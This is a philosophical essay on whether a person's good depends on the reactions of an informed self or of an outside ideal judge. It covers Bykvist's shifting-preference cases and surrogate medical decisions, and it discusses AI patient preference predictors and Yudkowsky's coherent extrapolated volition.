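On either proposal, the informed self loses its special position. If Inês's actual reactions in Toronto will make life there good or bad for her, her informed self can only predict those reactions, as the counsellor does. She should therefore listen to whichever predicts better, which will usually be the counsellor, since she can't ask her informed self.

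Bykvist's marriage example raises a problem for the appeal to future desires, because what someone will desire can depend on what she does now. Lin discusses the problem as it affects reasons for action. He proposes a solution and extends it to an important class of theories that do idealise, because they face a similar problem.

People also adapt their desires to what they can get. A woman who grew up where girls weren't allowed to study may want nothing more than to keep house, and if she gets what she wants, a theory based on actual desires seems to imply that she is doing well. Many would ask instead what she would want if she had grown up free. But *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that it is a mistake to use ideal conditions, of autonomy or anything else, to erase or replace such attitudes. The argument has some merit, since she might be insulted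 to hear that her contentment doesn't count because a hypothetical version of her would have wanted more. Still, when Clara buys wine she dislikes because she thinks she deserves nothing better, it is hard to believe that her actual desire settles what is good for her.

Lin isn't a subjectivist himself. He argues that nearly all subjectivist theories have implausible implications for newborn babies, and he is inclined to think that there are several basic goods, at least one of which doesn't essentially depend on a person's attitudes. A judge could only find out that a good of that kind is valuable, and for a newborn baby the judge has to be someone else.

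Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that the central idea of subjectivism requires us to idealise people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. He thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked that idealisation can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory.

We might inform Inês so that she forms new desires, perhaps for a branch of nursing she has never heard of. Or we might ask her to reflect until we can tell what she already values. Suppose she says that her father comes first, and also that nobody should give up a career for a parent. Her attitude is unclear until she resolves the conflict, so a theory that bases her good on her attitudes has its own reason to require reflection. That reason would answer Enoch without appealing to independent values. It would also justify using only her own idealised reactions, since a counsellor's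 attitudes could be coherent without settling what she values. But it wouldn't justify requiring full information, because she could resolve the conflict without learning anything about Canadian winters.

### The analogy with colour

In *Normative Reasons*, Jurjako explores two ways of answering Enoch. One is to revise what we think we are committed to when we talk about reasons. He supports this with an analogy to colour. If colours depend on our responses, so that to be red is to look red to certain observers in certain conditions, it doesn't follow that every observer and condition must count. A white shirt looks red under a red lamp, but we say it is white and take it to the window to check.

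The analogy also shows why revision needn't be drastic. Many people probably think of redness as something on the surface of a tomato that would be there even if nobody could see. If scientists persuade them that this is wrong, they can change their minds about what redness is and still check a shirt's color in daylight. Similarly, people who stop believing in independent reasons could still inform themselves before they decide.

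This shows that a property can depend on responses even when only some responses count. We still need a reason to prefer the window to the lamp, which is probably that people usually see things in daylight and need colour words they can all use. That reason favours normal observers over extraordinary ones. We don't take the true colour of a shirt to be how it would look to someone with unlimited powers of sight. The analogy therefore gives more support to a modest idealisation, such as Brandt's available information, than to a judge like Lonnie-Plus.

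A modest idealisation may be enough for practical purposes. The 2025 paper *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories based on actual, informed and ideal preferences, and defends the informed version against objections from economics and the philosophy of science. It concludes that philosophers and welfare economists are justified in relying on such theories. An economist could use informed preferences without answering Enoch's question, because these preferences would be useful evidence whether they determined what makes people better off or only indicated it.

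The colour analogy allows either judge, but it suits an outside adviser better. Better light may not help a colour-blind man tell whether a tomato is ripe, so he will ask someone with normal sight. He and his friends need a common standard for the colour of tomatoes, and his eyes can't provide it. But if he is choosing paint for his bedroom, how the walls will look to him matters much more.

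## What if ideal judges disagree?

A theory that bases value on the reactions of ideal judges needs those judges to largely agree, but they may know everything and still disagree. Looking at a tomato in daylight settles an argument about its colour only because most people see tomatoes in much the same way.

Ideal judges could disagree in three ways. Inês's informed self might value adventure more than living near family, while her brother Rui's informed self values it less. Two outside judges with the same excellent qualifications might disagree about whether she wrongs Rui by leaving. And Inês may have several informed selves, depending on which life she leads or how she gets her information, and they may want different things for her.

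### Who are "we"?

Lewis lets the "we" in his definition be a large group or a small one. Nolan explains that its size may depend on how many people share the relevant dispositions. If everybody with full imaginative acquaintance would want to want kindness, Inês can call kindness a value on behalf of all of us. If only some people would want to want adventure, she speaks for them when she calls it a value, and if nobody else would, she speaks only for herself.

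Disagreement among ideal judges doesn't refute Lewis's theory, but it does change what people are talking about when they call something a value. Suppose Inês says that adventure is a value and Rui says that it isn't. If their dispositions differ, the "we" in Lewis's theory may refer to a different group for each of them. In that case both are right, and they aren't contradicting each other, although they thought they were. They may not be able to tell whether this has happened, since neither knows what the other would value under ideal conditions.

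Smith thought that morality couldn't be relative in this way. He noticed that someone's desires can be informed, coherent and suitably general, but still idiosyncratic. To exclude arbitrary desires, he required in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that everyone whose beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism would *converge* on the same desires. He restated this requirement thirty years later. The requirement is risky, because if fully rational people wouldn't converge on anything, his theory implies that nothing is desirable and nobody has a reason to do anything.

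Convergence doesn't require everyone to have the same tastes. Smith expected the shared non-moral desires to be variations on a desire to satisfy whatever desires one happens to have. If Inês and Rui were fully rational, they could therefore agree that people who love snow should live where it snows. Agreement about personal good is then fairly plausible, but only because what is good for each person again depends on that person's own desires.

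Agreement about morality is harder to believe in. We could guarantee it by calling people rational only if they reached the approved conclusions, but that agreement would prove nothing. If rationality requires only information, imagination and coherence, it is hard to say what mistake a consistently selfish man must be making. In the 1989 symposium with Lewis, Smith allowed that if reason supplied no moral principles, we could fall back on a relativistic dispositional theory. He now says that his route in *The Moral Problem* "leads to a dead end", but he hasn't become a relativist. He hopes instead to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent, a being that can know what the world is like and satisfy its desires in it.

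Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, points out that Smith gives everyone the same process of deliberation and all the relevant facts, so any remaining disagreement must come from the psychology people started with, including their desires. He also mentions Christine Korsgaard's argument that if the standards of sound deliberation are demanding enough, what people wanted at the start won't matter.

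Anyone who wants Inês's informed self in particular to be the judge faces a dilemma. If her starting desires make no difference to the final verdict, her informed self and the counsellor's will agree, and she has no reason to prefer her own. If they do make a difference, she has a reason, but value will vary from person to person.

Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes two ways in which disagreement could ruin a dispositional theory. If a value has to appeal to everybody, there may be no values. If it only has to appeal to a particular person or group, we get values-for-me and values-for-you, and people who seem to disagree are talking past each other. Egan's solution is to treat value judgements as *de se*, that is, about oneself in the way Lewis took desires to be.

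Roughly, when Inês considers whether adventure is valuable, she considers whether to ascribe to herself the property of being disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Rui considers whether to ascribe the same property to himself. They therefore have a common subject, but she can be correct to ascribe the property to herself and he can be correct to reject it.

It isn't clear that this is enough for a disagreement. Inês also ascribes to herself the property of being a nurse, and Rui doesn't, but that gives them nothing to argue about. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, considers two alternatives to the simpler view that value words get part of their content from the speaker's context. Both are intended to solve the problem of disagreement, and he argues that neither does. Perhaps the best reply on Egan's behalf is that Inês and Rui have a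 practical reason to agree about what matters, since they have to share the care of their father, but no reason to share a profession. This explains why they keep arguing, but they could argue for years and both be correct throughout.

### When outside judges disagree

Firth's ideal observer was supposed to avoid this problem by being the same for everyone, but many different individuals could fit his description.

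Richard Brandt argued in a 1955 reply to Firth's 1952 paper that two observers could have all the traits Firth required and still react differently to the same act. Brandt had recently studied the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona, and he reported that Hopi children sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds died, and that adults didn't object. He looked for a belief that would explain this, such as that birds don't feel pain, but found none. If the Hopi and their critics already agreed about the facts, it is unclear why omniscience would make them react the same way.

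Firth defended his theory in the same journal that year. A defender can point out that the observer must vividly imagine the bird's pain as well as know about it, and that very few people in any culture do this. Imagining it might well remove some indifference to animals. But two observers could imagine the pain equally vividly and still disagree about how much it matters compared with the children's fun. The observer must also be an otherwise normal human being, and normal people differ a good deal in temperament and upbringing, so observers who meet this requirement can still disagree.

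We could add more traits until all the observers agreed, but we would need a better reason for each trait than that it excludes observers who disagree with us.

If ideal observers disagree, the result depends on one word in the definition. Suppose one would approve of Inês's leaving and another would disapprove.

- If an act is right when **every** ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong when every one would disapprove, leaving is neither right nor wrong.
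- If the approval or disapproval of **some** ideal observer is enough, leaving is both.
- If each speaker means an ideal observer with **the speaker's own** background, leaving can be right when Inês says so and wrong when Rui does.

Firth's own definition requires every ideal observer to react the same way. Inês says that leaving is right, and Rui says that it is wrong. If the observers are divided, Inês and Rui still contradict each other, but both are mistaken because neither judgment matches the reaction of every observer.

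This may be less strange than it sounds. Nolan quotes Lewis's conviction that values conflict in such a way "that even God could not pursue some without betraying others". If Inês has to betray either her father or her vocation, we might expect perfect judges to disagree, and "neither simply right nor simply wrong" may fairly describe what she does. That description would be much harder to accept if the judges disagreed about torture.

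### Too many voices

Even if we consider only Inês, her ideal judge may give more than one verdict. The judge in Sobel's amnesia model changed its opinion of the nun and the surgeon depending on whose life it was living. crazy88 and a co-author call this the "too many voices" objection. The theory doesn't specify which of the judge's opinions has authority.

The objection doesn't depend on memory or superhuman powers. Bykvist shows this with the example of a person, whom we can call Teresa, who would rather be single if she were married and married if she were single. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and find that hers falls short. If she stays single, she will be less exacting and will like the idea of being married. In Bykvist's numbers for her attitudes, a positive number means she favours a life, a negative number means she dislikes it, and zero means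 she is indifferent.

| | Her attitude to being married | Her attitude to being single | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she is married | −2 | 0 | Being single |
| If she is single | 8 | 6 | Being married |

We might judge what is better for Teresa by what she actually prefers. She is single, so she prefers marriage, and marriage is better for her. But if she marries, she will prefer the single life, so that will be better for her. Whichever life she leads, the other one is better. She also can't use this standard to decide, because she would have to know what she was going to do before she could work out what was best, and by then she would have nothing left to decide.

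We could always use the preferences she has today as the standard. This gives a stable answer, but it means judging her married life by the preferences of someone who isn't living it, however much marriage would change her.

More information may resolve the disagreement, since Teresa may lose interest in being married if she learns that she would dislike it. Bykvist agrees that this will happen if she wants to be married only on condition that she would still want it. But some desires have no such condition. If she thinks marriage is sacred, she may want to be married even in a future where she no longer cares about it, just as an honest person wants to be honest even in a future where he has become a liar. The single Teresa and the married Teresa could then both be fully informed and still disagree.

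We could also say that marriage is better *relative to* the single Teresa and worse relative to the married one. Both statements are true, but she wanted to know which life would be better for her, and she can't learn that from them.

A last suggestion is to rank one life above another only if the person would prefer it whichever of the two she led. This gives no answer in Teresa's case, since neither life passes the test. With three lives, it can give an impossible answer. Suppose Inês could stay in Lisbon, move to Toronto or enter a convent, and that her preferences would follow a pattern Bykvist describes.

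| If she lives in | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Lisbon | Convent, Lisbon, Toronto |
| Toronto | Lisbon, Toronto, convent |
| The convent | Toronto, convent, Lisbon |

Suppose a majority vote among the three versions of Inês settles which life is better for her. The Inês in Lisbon and the Inês in Toronto both prefer Lisbon to Toronto, so Lisbon is better than Toronto. The Inês in Toronto and the Inês in the convent both prefer Toronto to the convent, so Toronto is better than the convent. But the Inês in Lisbon and the Inês in the convent both prefer the convent to Lisbon, so the convent is better than Lisbon. Although each version's ranking is consistent, Inês would keep moving in a circle if she followed the majority.

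### Letting each self judge only its own life

Bykvist's solution is to judge each life by how Teresa would feel about it if she were living it, rather than to compare both lives from one point of view. What she would think of marriage if she were single is therefore irrelevant. In the first table, she would dislike being married if she were married (−2) and favour being single if she were single (6), so staying single is better for her.

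On Bykvist's view, one life can be better for someone even if she would prefer the other whichever she led. Suppose that if Inês took job A, she would be indifferent to it (0) and dislike the thought of job B (−2). If she took job B, she would like it (6) but like the thought of job A more (8). She would prefer A in either case. But she would be indifferent to her life in A and glad of her life in B, so on Bykvist's view B is better for her. This seems right, at least if how she feels about her life in B already includes any regret she would have there.

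The solution requires us to compare how strongly two possible versions of a person favour their lives. Bykvist replies that we make comparisons like this all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. And in Teresa's case we only need to know that one attitude is negative and the other positive.

A more serious difficulty is that a life can score highest because it lowers a person's standards. Teresa is content to be single partly because she will never become a perfectionist about marriage. If a cult could make her delighted to spend her life scrubbing its floors, that life might get the highest score. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes are rational and autonomous, which would presumably rule out the cult. But someone then has to decide which changes leave a person's attitudes autonomous, and Teresa's possible selves may disagree about that too. Bykvist also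 leaves aside preferences that change over time within one life.

In his solution, as in the theories that don't idealise, an informed adviser's only task is to predict how Teresa would feel about each life.

### Which informed self?

So far we have assumed that there is one correct way to inform a person, and that she ends up with different preferences only because she has led different lives. Joe Carlsmith questions this in his 2021 essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values*. He discusses the view that what someone should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value, and argues that there are many ways to produce that version.

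Inês could read for a thousand years, live many lives, argue with copies of herself, or let the copies take drugs that make them more compassionate. She could hear her aunt's opinion of her father first or last. These procedures might produce people who want very different things but all have the facts right. To get a single answer about what is valuable for her, we have to choose a procedure.

The facts about the world don't seem to settle which procedure to choose. We could ask Inês, but her present attitudes are the ones the procedure was supposed to improve, and she may have no opinion about most of the procedures. We could ask her informed self instead, but we don't know which informed self to ask until we have chosen a procedure, and each one may recommend the procedure that produced it.

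Even if Inês clearly favours one procedure, Carlsmith doubts that its verdict should be final. Suppose the procedure she trusts produces a vast and alien intelligence that longs for a world she can't understand. She could have that world or one full of happy puppies, whose appeal she already sees. Requiring her to give up the puppies would put her opinion about procedures above her opinion about puppies, even though both are just opinions she has now.

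Lillehammer had raised a similar problem about sound deliberation. If a person's present desires determine which ways of deliberating are sound, she could make a way of deliberating sound just by wanting to use it, even if nobody could use it. For example, no one can follow the rule "act only on false beliefs", because they would need true beliefs about which of their beliefs were false. If her desires don't determine what is sound, she has reasons to deliberate in certain ways whatever she wants, and these are external reasons of the kind Williams rejected. In *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* (2000), Lillehammer despairs of finding a satisfactory account of reasons for action that doesn't rely on norms independent of our responses.

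A theorist of personal good can reasonably answer this dilemma by accepting independent standards of logic and evidence but no independent standard of what is good for Inês. However, logic and evidence don't rule out any of Carlsmith's procedures, since none of them requires a mistake.

One reply to Carlsmith is that Inês should improve herself in small steps, taking each step only if she approves of it after the last. She might begin by getting some sleep, then decide what to read once she is rested. This seems sensible and is much better than handing her life over to a stranger, but people have conflicting desires, and an early step can strengthen some of them over others. If the rested Inês first spends a month with her father, she may choose different later steps than if she first spends a month in Toronto, and she can approve of every step either way.

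A better reply is to look for verdicts that all reasonable procedures share. Every informed version of the man with the petrol will want him to leave it alone, so that is settled. If half the informed versions of Inês favour Toronto and half favour Lisbon, we can say that neither is determinately better for her. The theory then won't answer every question, but it keeps the answers we were most confident of. We still have to say which procedures are reasonable. The drugs are a hard case, because one person may see them as a cure for coldness and another as a kind of brainwashing.

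Carlsmith thinks imagined wiser versions of ourselves can still advise us. But he thinks none of them already determines the right answer, so each of us has to decide which to consult and how far to trust them.

### What each choice of judge costs

If a person's own informed reactions constitute value, value is relative to persons. This is hardly a problem for personal good, since the same city needn't suit both Inês and her colleague, but it is a serious problem for morality. Inês and Rui want to know what she owes him, and one answer relative to her and another relative to him won't settle that question.

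Value may also be relative to times. Egan (2021), in *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?*, describes domains that seem less than fully objective, where the correct view may vary across people or times. For personal good, variation across times is harder to accept than variation across people. Suppose Inês's informed self at thirty would want her to have gone to Toronto, but at sixty would want her to have stayed. She and her colleague can choose differently, but at thirty she has to choose for herself at sixty as well. If each verdict is correct at its own time, she still doesn't know which one to act on.

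An outside judge avoids this relativity only if we can say which outsider it is. Two counsellors might know the same facts, reason equally well and care equally about Inês, yet one values comfort more and tells her to stay, while the other values achievement more and tells her to go. If she follows the one whose priorities are closer to hers, her own attitudes have decided the matter. If she asks a third counsellor to decide, she needs a reason to trust the third. She could go by what most counsellors think, but the majority might change if the profession recruited more ambitious people, and it would be odd if that changed what was good for her.

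The disagreement is much less troubling if the counsellors are only trying to discover a fact. When two watches show different times, at least one of them is wrong. If both counsellors are predicting how Inês would feel about living in Toronto, she can ask which of them has usually been right about nurses like her.

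## Whose preferences should be followed when acting for someone else?

Suppose Inês stays in Lisbon, and a few months later her father, Duarte, has a severe stroke. He can't speak or follow a conversation, and he has left no instructions about his care. The doctors ask Inês and Rui whether to put him on a ventilator.

Inês and Rui need a way to estimate tonight whether the ventilator would be good for Duarte, not a theory of what makes things good for him. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson rely on this difference in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), a version of which crazy88 and a co-author had posted on LessWrong. They think that a definition of what is valuable for a person has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, so a single absurd result can refute it, whereas a method of finding out what is valuable only has to be reasonably accurate.

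The best estimator may therefore be someone other than the judge who sets the standard, as with Clara and her wine merchant. For Duarte, it might be his daughter, his doctor or a computer program.

### Substituted judgement and best interests

Medical ethics has two main standards for a *surrogate*, someone who decides on a patient's behalf. Under *substituted judgement*, Inês and Rui should choose what Duarte would choose if he were able to decide. Under *best interests*, they should choose whatever would best promote his overall well-being.

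*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into two parts. One is a factual question about what Duarte would have decided in his present circumstances. The other is the moral claim that it is right to do what he would have decided. If Rui is sure that his father would have refused the ventilator but can't bring himself to let him die, he is disputing the moral claim. In many parts of the world he isn't free to act on that disagreement, because surrogates have to follow the patient's wishes even when they think something else would be better for the patient.

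Substituted judgement roughly corresponds to consulting Duarte's informed self, because both rely on his own psychology. The best-interests standard is closer to consulting an outside adviser, because someone else who cares about him can supply the answer. But substituted judgement assumes only that Duarte can decide, not that he is fully informed. Suppose he always believed, wrongly, that nobody who goes on a ventilator ever comes off it. He would have refused one with all his faculties intact, while his informed self might accept. A surrogate who goes by best interests also considers what the patient wanted. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* treats the patient's preferences as central to both standards.

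We also have to treat substituted judgement as a form of self-advice. Duarte's children need to ask what a clear-headed Duarte would want them to do for him as he is now, in a hospital bed and unable to decide for himself. If he could decide for himself, he would rightly tell them to stop deciding for him, but that gives them no reason to stop while he can't.

Hawkins (2021), in *Theory without Theories*, complains that medical ethicists often assume that a patient is best off when he gets what he stably values. On that assumption, the two standards would nearly always agree. She thinks that this assumption and the older one, that whatever doctors normally do in such cases is best for the patient, are useful rules of thumb that fail too often. For example, Duarte may have valued independence above everything and still have been very glad of a year of being looked after, if someone had talked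 him into it. So Inês could predict her father's choice perfectly without knowing what would be good for him.

### How well do relatives predict?

The best test of a surrogate's decision would be to compare it with what the patient wants at that moment, but the patient can't tell anyone. Researchers therefore put imaginary cases to people who can still answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* quotes one in which a stroke has left the person in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. The person says which treatments he would want, and his surrogate predicts his answer without hearing it.

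In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed sixteen studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences. The studies covered 151 scenarios, more than 90% of them about treatment needed to save or sustain life, and collected 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

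It is hard to tell from this figure how much relatives know. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates do no better than chance, but if "chance" means tossing a coin over a yes-or-no question, 68% is clearly better. But that is a very low standard. If seven people in ten would refuse a ventilator in a certain condition, a stranger who had never met Duarte could score 70% by always answering "refuse". Inês would have to do better than that stranger to show that she knows something about her father in particular.

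Accuracy also varies widely between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gathers studies in which the typical rate of agreement was 71%, but the rates ranged from 33% to 100%. In one of these studies, of fifty pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In another, of sixty pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about his values with a member of the research team. Shalowitz and colleagues found no overall benefit from such discussions. Perhaps the benefit depends on what people discuss. If Duarte once said over dinner that he wouldn't want to end up "like a vegetable", Inês still doesn't know whether he would accept ten days on a ventilator with an even chance of going home.

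Patients' preferences can also change. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Even a daughter who remembers exactly what her father said last year could therefore be wrong about what he would want now.

### Why people advise what they wouldn't choose

Inês could know what her father would want and still recommend something else, because people tend to decide differently for others than for themselves. *Advice versus choice* (Dana and Cain, 2015) reviews research on this. In one survey, female gynaecologists and obstetricians advised patients to have mammograms earlier and more often than they had them themselves. Some may have been putting off their own, but a meta-analysis of eighteen studies also found that people avoid risk more when they choose for others, almost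 only when the other person could lose something. One likely reason is that we share other people's pain more readily than their pleasure. Another is that people are rarely blamed for being too careful on someone else's behalf, and those who expect to answer for a decision stick more closely to the status quo.

Danziger, Montal and Barkan, in *Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice*, found that advisers can also be bolder than choosers. In most of their six studies, they randomly assigned students either to make a decision or to advise someone else on it. One study described a biology graduate who has always wanted to be a doctor and gets a place at medical school just after a drug company has offered him a well-paid job. Another study used a real decision. Students played an online guessing game with a stranger who was working for the researchers. Partway through, she asked some of them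 to volunteer, unpaid, for a doctoral student's experiments, and asked others whether she herself should volunteer.

| The idealistic option | Choosers who took it | Advisers who recommended it |
|---|---|---|
| A class partner who is considerate but often late with work | 52% | 76% |
| Medical school instead of the well-paid job | 43% | 69% |
| Volunteering for the experiments | 36% | 100% |
| The idealistic side of a real dilemma they remembered | 35% | 51% |

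When the experiments were to take place the following week, the advisers recommended giving up 44 minutes on average. The choosers offered 6.

Danziger and colleagues think that advisers are more distant from the decision, so they think about why one would do something, while choosers think about how they would manage it. To test this, they had some advisers first answer questions about how to stay healthy, a topic unrelated to careers. Only 45% of these advisers recommended medical school, about the same as the proportion of choosers who chose it. Questions about why one should stay healthy made no difference. In a separate study, 75% of advisers recommended medical school, but only 54% did when they first imagined what they would do in the graduate's place.

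Dana and Cain suggest why advisers are too cautious in one body of research and too idealistic in another. People urge others to take risks that society admires, such as asking someone out on a date, and urge safety where nobody admires risk, as in medicine. On this view, advisers lean towards whatever is easiest to defend. Rui might choose the ventilator for this reason, since no cousin will reproach him for keeping his father alive.

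Dana and Cain recommend asking an adviser "What would you do?" instead of "What should I do?" They argue that most people are in the majority most of the time, so an adviser who projects his own tastes will usually be roughly right. This is sensible if we know nothing unusual about the person being advised. But Clara would have got bad advice by asking this of her wine merchant, who loves oak. If Rui asks what he would want in his father's place, he may learn only about himself.

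These experiments show that a well-meaning adviser can't be trusted to recommend what he would choose himself. They don't show whether the advice or the choice was the mistake, because Danziger and colleagues didn't measure how the decisions turned out. A graduate may turn down medicine and regret it for decades, or follow his friends' idealistic advice and hate the seven years of study.

The results bear on how to define an ideal adviser, though they don't refute theories that appeal to one, since none of these students had full information or perfect judgement. In the hypothetical dilemmas, advisers and choosers read the same facts, so missing facts can't explain why their answers differed, and giving an ordinary adviser more facts might not remove the difference. Railton did more than add facts when he asked what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were about to step into Lonnie's place. The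 advisers who imagined making the choice themselves did something similar, and it changed what many of them recommended.

### Predicting patients with statistics and language models

Pressure from a patient's family would not affect a computer program's prediction of what he wants. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed such a program, called a *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts its history. Researchers would ask large numbers of people about themselves, their values and the treatments they would want in various illnesses. A statistical model could then estimate what a man of Duarte's age, education and religion would most likely want.

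*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working version to use machine learning. It uses data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, one on data a hospital is likely to have, and one on richer information about the person's own preferences. They tested each on people whose answers it hadn't seen. The best was right 70.6% of the time, and all three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners. The comparison with partners is more informative than the tiny improvement on the 68% in the older studies, because it concerns the same people and the same decision.

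Some critics object that a predictor of this kind doesn't respect the patient's autonomy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) explains that they think a decision about Duarte's treatment should reflect his own values, not what is usual among people of his age or race. If we only want to track his preferences, the objection has little force, since a correlation that gives the right answer is as useful as a reason that does. But Duarte might have wanted more than that. He might have resented even a correct decision if it was based on his postcode, as people do when an insurer treats them that way.

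*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes to meet the objection with a language model trained further on material from the patient himself. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to the proposal's critics, likens the result to a "digital psychological twin". It would encode Duarte's own values, and so would be closer to his informed self than to a survey. The predictor was still a proposal at the time of the reply.

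Related tests give some idea of its prospects. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4, by now an old model, predicted choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy. In a further experiment, its accuracy was 53% when given five of a patient's earlier answers and 64% when given ten, then levelled off. But *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, by Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir, appears to describe the same project, and it says the fifty "patients" were synthetic, constructed from choices that real patients had made about cancer care. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, adds that results of about 70% come from data in which people's preferences were much alike, and that it is unclear how well the method works when they differ.

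*Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* shows more clearly the difference between predicting people in general and predicting one person. The researchers had a language model imitate particular people, using all their answers to an earlier survey. These twins were accurate about 75% of the time, which was not significantly better than imitations that used only demographic data. The full record did make the twins' answers correlate better with the real people's, but the correlation was still modest, and the twins varied less from one another than the real people did. So a twin of Duarte might mostly reflect what is typical of a Portuguese pensioner, and Inês might trust it too much because it used his turns of phrase.

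Better predictions of what a patient would have chosen wouldn't settle whether to follow that choice or his best interests. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one, because they had gone by the patient's best interests and not by what he would have chosen. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictors for best-interests decisions too. That makes sense if a patient's preferences are evidence of what is good for him, but somebody still has to decide how strong the evidence is.

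All these programs also predict what people would say, even if it rests on a mistaken belief. If Duarte believed that nobody comes off a ventilator, a perfectly accurate program would predict that he would refuse one.

### Bleach in the glass

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took up this problem on a much larger scale, asking what goal to give an AI far more intelligent than people. He proposed that it act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish to be. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes only where they agree.

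Suppose a man reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An AI that had learned to predict him perfectly would predict that he will drink it. If the AI's goal were to help him do whatever he was about to do, it would pass him the glass.

In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post, Yudkowsky describes how the AI could do better. It first builds a model of how the man makes decisions, separating what he ultimately wants from what he believes about the world. It then replaces his beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the decision again. The goal in the model is still to drink water, but the model now includes the fact that the glass contains bleach, so it selects the tap.

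Inês could do the same for her father without a computer. She knows he loved being at home with his family and dreaded depending on strangers. She can keep those aims, replace his belief about ventilators with what the doctors tell her about his chances, and ask what follows.

Yudkowsky prefers this to giving the AI a list of good things because people value many different things, and its programmers might leave one out. He also wants instructions that a programmer could use. A chess program can't use the instruction to make "good moves", but it can approximate a search for moves that lead to a recognisably won position, even though no computer can search every line of play. Theories of the informed self attract him because "add true beliefs and think for longer" sounds like an instruction that a program could approximate in the same way.

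However, the model of the person has to be good. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how far language models share people's moral values, tested whether the models could predict a person's decisions after seeing twenty of their others. The examples hardly improved the models' predictions. But a simple statistical model fitted to the same twenty decisions was right 82% of the time, or 76% in a version of the task that allowed for indecision. So the people were fairly predictable, but the language models weren't using the information in the examples.

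Aims are also harder to separate from beliefs than they are in the bleach example. Suppose Duarte's horror of ventilators dates from watching his wife die on one. The horror may be a single feeling, which would fade if he saw a few people recover and return if he heard the machine, rather than a belief we could correct combined with an aim we should keep. Yudkowsky concedes that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that getting coherent preferences from it would take more than replacing some beliefs and running the model forward.

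### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether Sobel's objections to the fully informed judge also apply to CEV. They focus on extrapolating one person's wishes, because we may need to do at least some of that before we can combine everyone's wishes. All the objections seem at first to apply, since an extrapolated Duarte could also contradict himself, go mad or think the real Duarte better off dead.

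Their answer is a parliament of selves, adapted from an idea of Nick Bostrom's. We would simulate Duarte from different starting points in his life, and these selves could vote and trade votes. The Duarte who starts at thirty might give way on the ventilator if the Duarte who starts at seventy gives way on something that matters more to the younger man.

This would be a strange definition of Duarte's good, since it is hard to believe that what is good for him depends on whether a parliament of imaginary Duartes needs a simple majority or two thirds. It is more attractive as a method. Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how such a parliament had voted, and most people would probably agree. The method also replaces Sobel's conflicting voices with one decision.

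They do mention some new difficulties. If most of the lives open to someone would drive him mad, a parliament whose members are chosen at random will have a mad majority. And a simulation accurate enough to be useful might itself be a person with moral claims on us, so asking simulations of Duarte about a ventilator might mean creating hundreds of people. A reader of the post adds that nobody thinks a parliament is the final answer to how we should weigh different people's well-being against each other, and asks why it should work any better inside one person.

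Muehlhauser and Williamson can reply that they only need an estimate, but we can't measure how good it is. Researchers could score surrogates' answers against the patients' own, but nobody has a record of what anyone's informed self wants. So if one parliament votes for the ventilator and another, with different rules, votes against it, we can't check which was right. We could test the method on easy cases, such as whether it stops people drinking bleach, and hope that it works as well on hard ones.

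Yudkowsky calls the parliament the best model so far for handling conflicting voices, but he answers two of Sobel's other objections differently. He suspects that the informed self looks down on ordinary lives because people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and feel losses roughly twice as strongly as gains. To the informed self, being Duarte would be an enormous loss. Yudkowsky would correct this habit during extrapolation, since it makes people's preferences inconsistent anyway, and would give the corrected judge accurate knowledge of how the real Duarte would feel about each outcome. The judge could then see that Duarte would greatly enjoy an afternoon in the garden. This reply seems promising if the corrected judge still cares about such pleasures.

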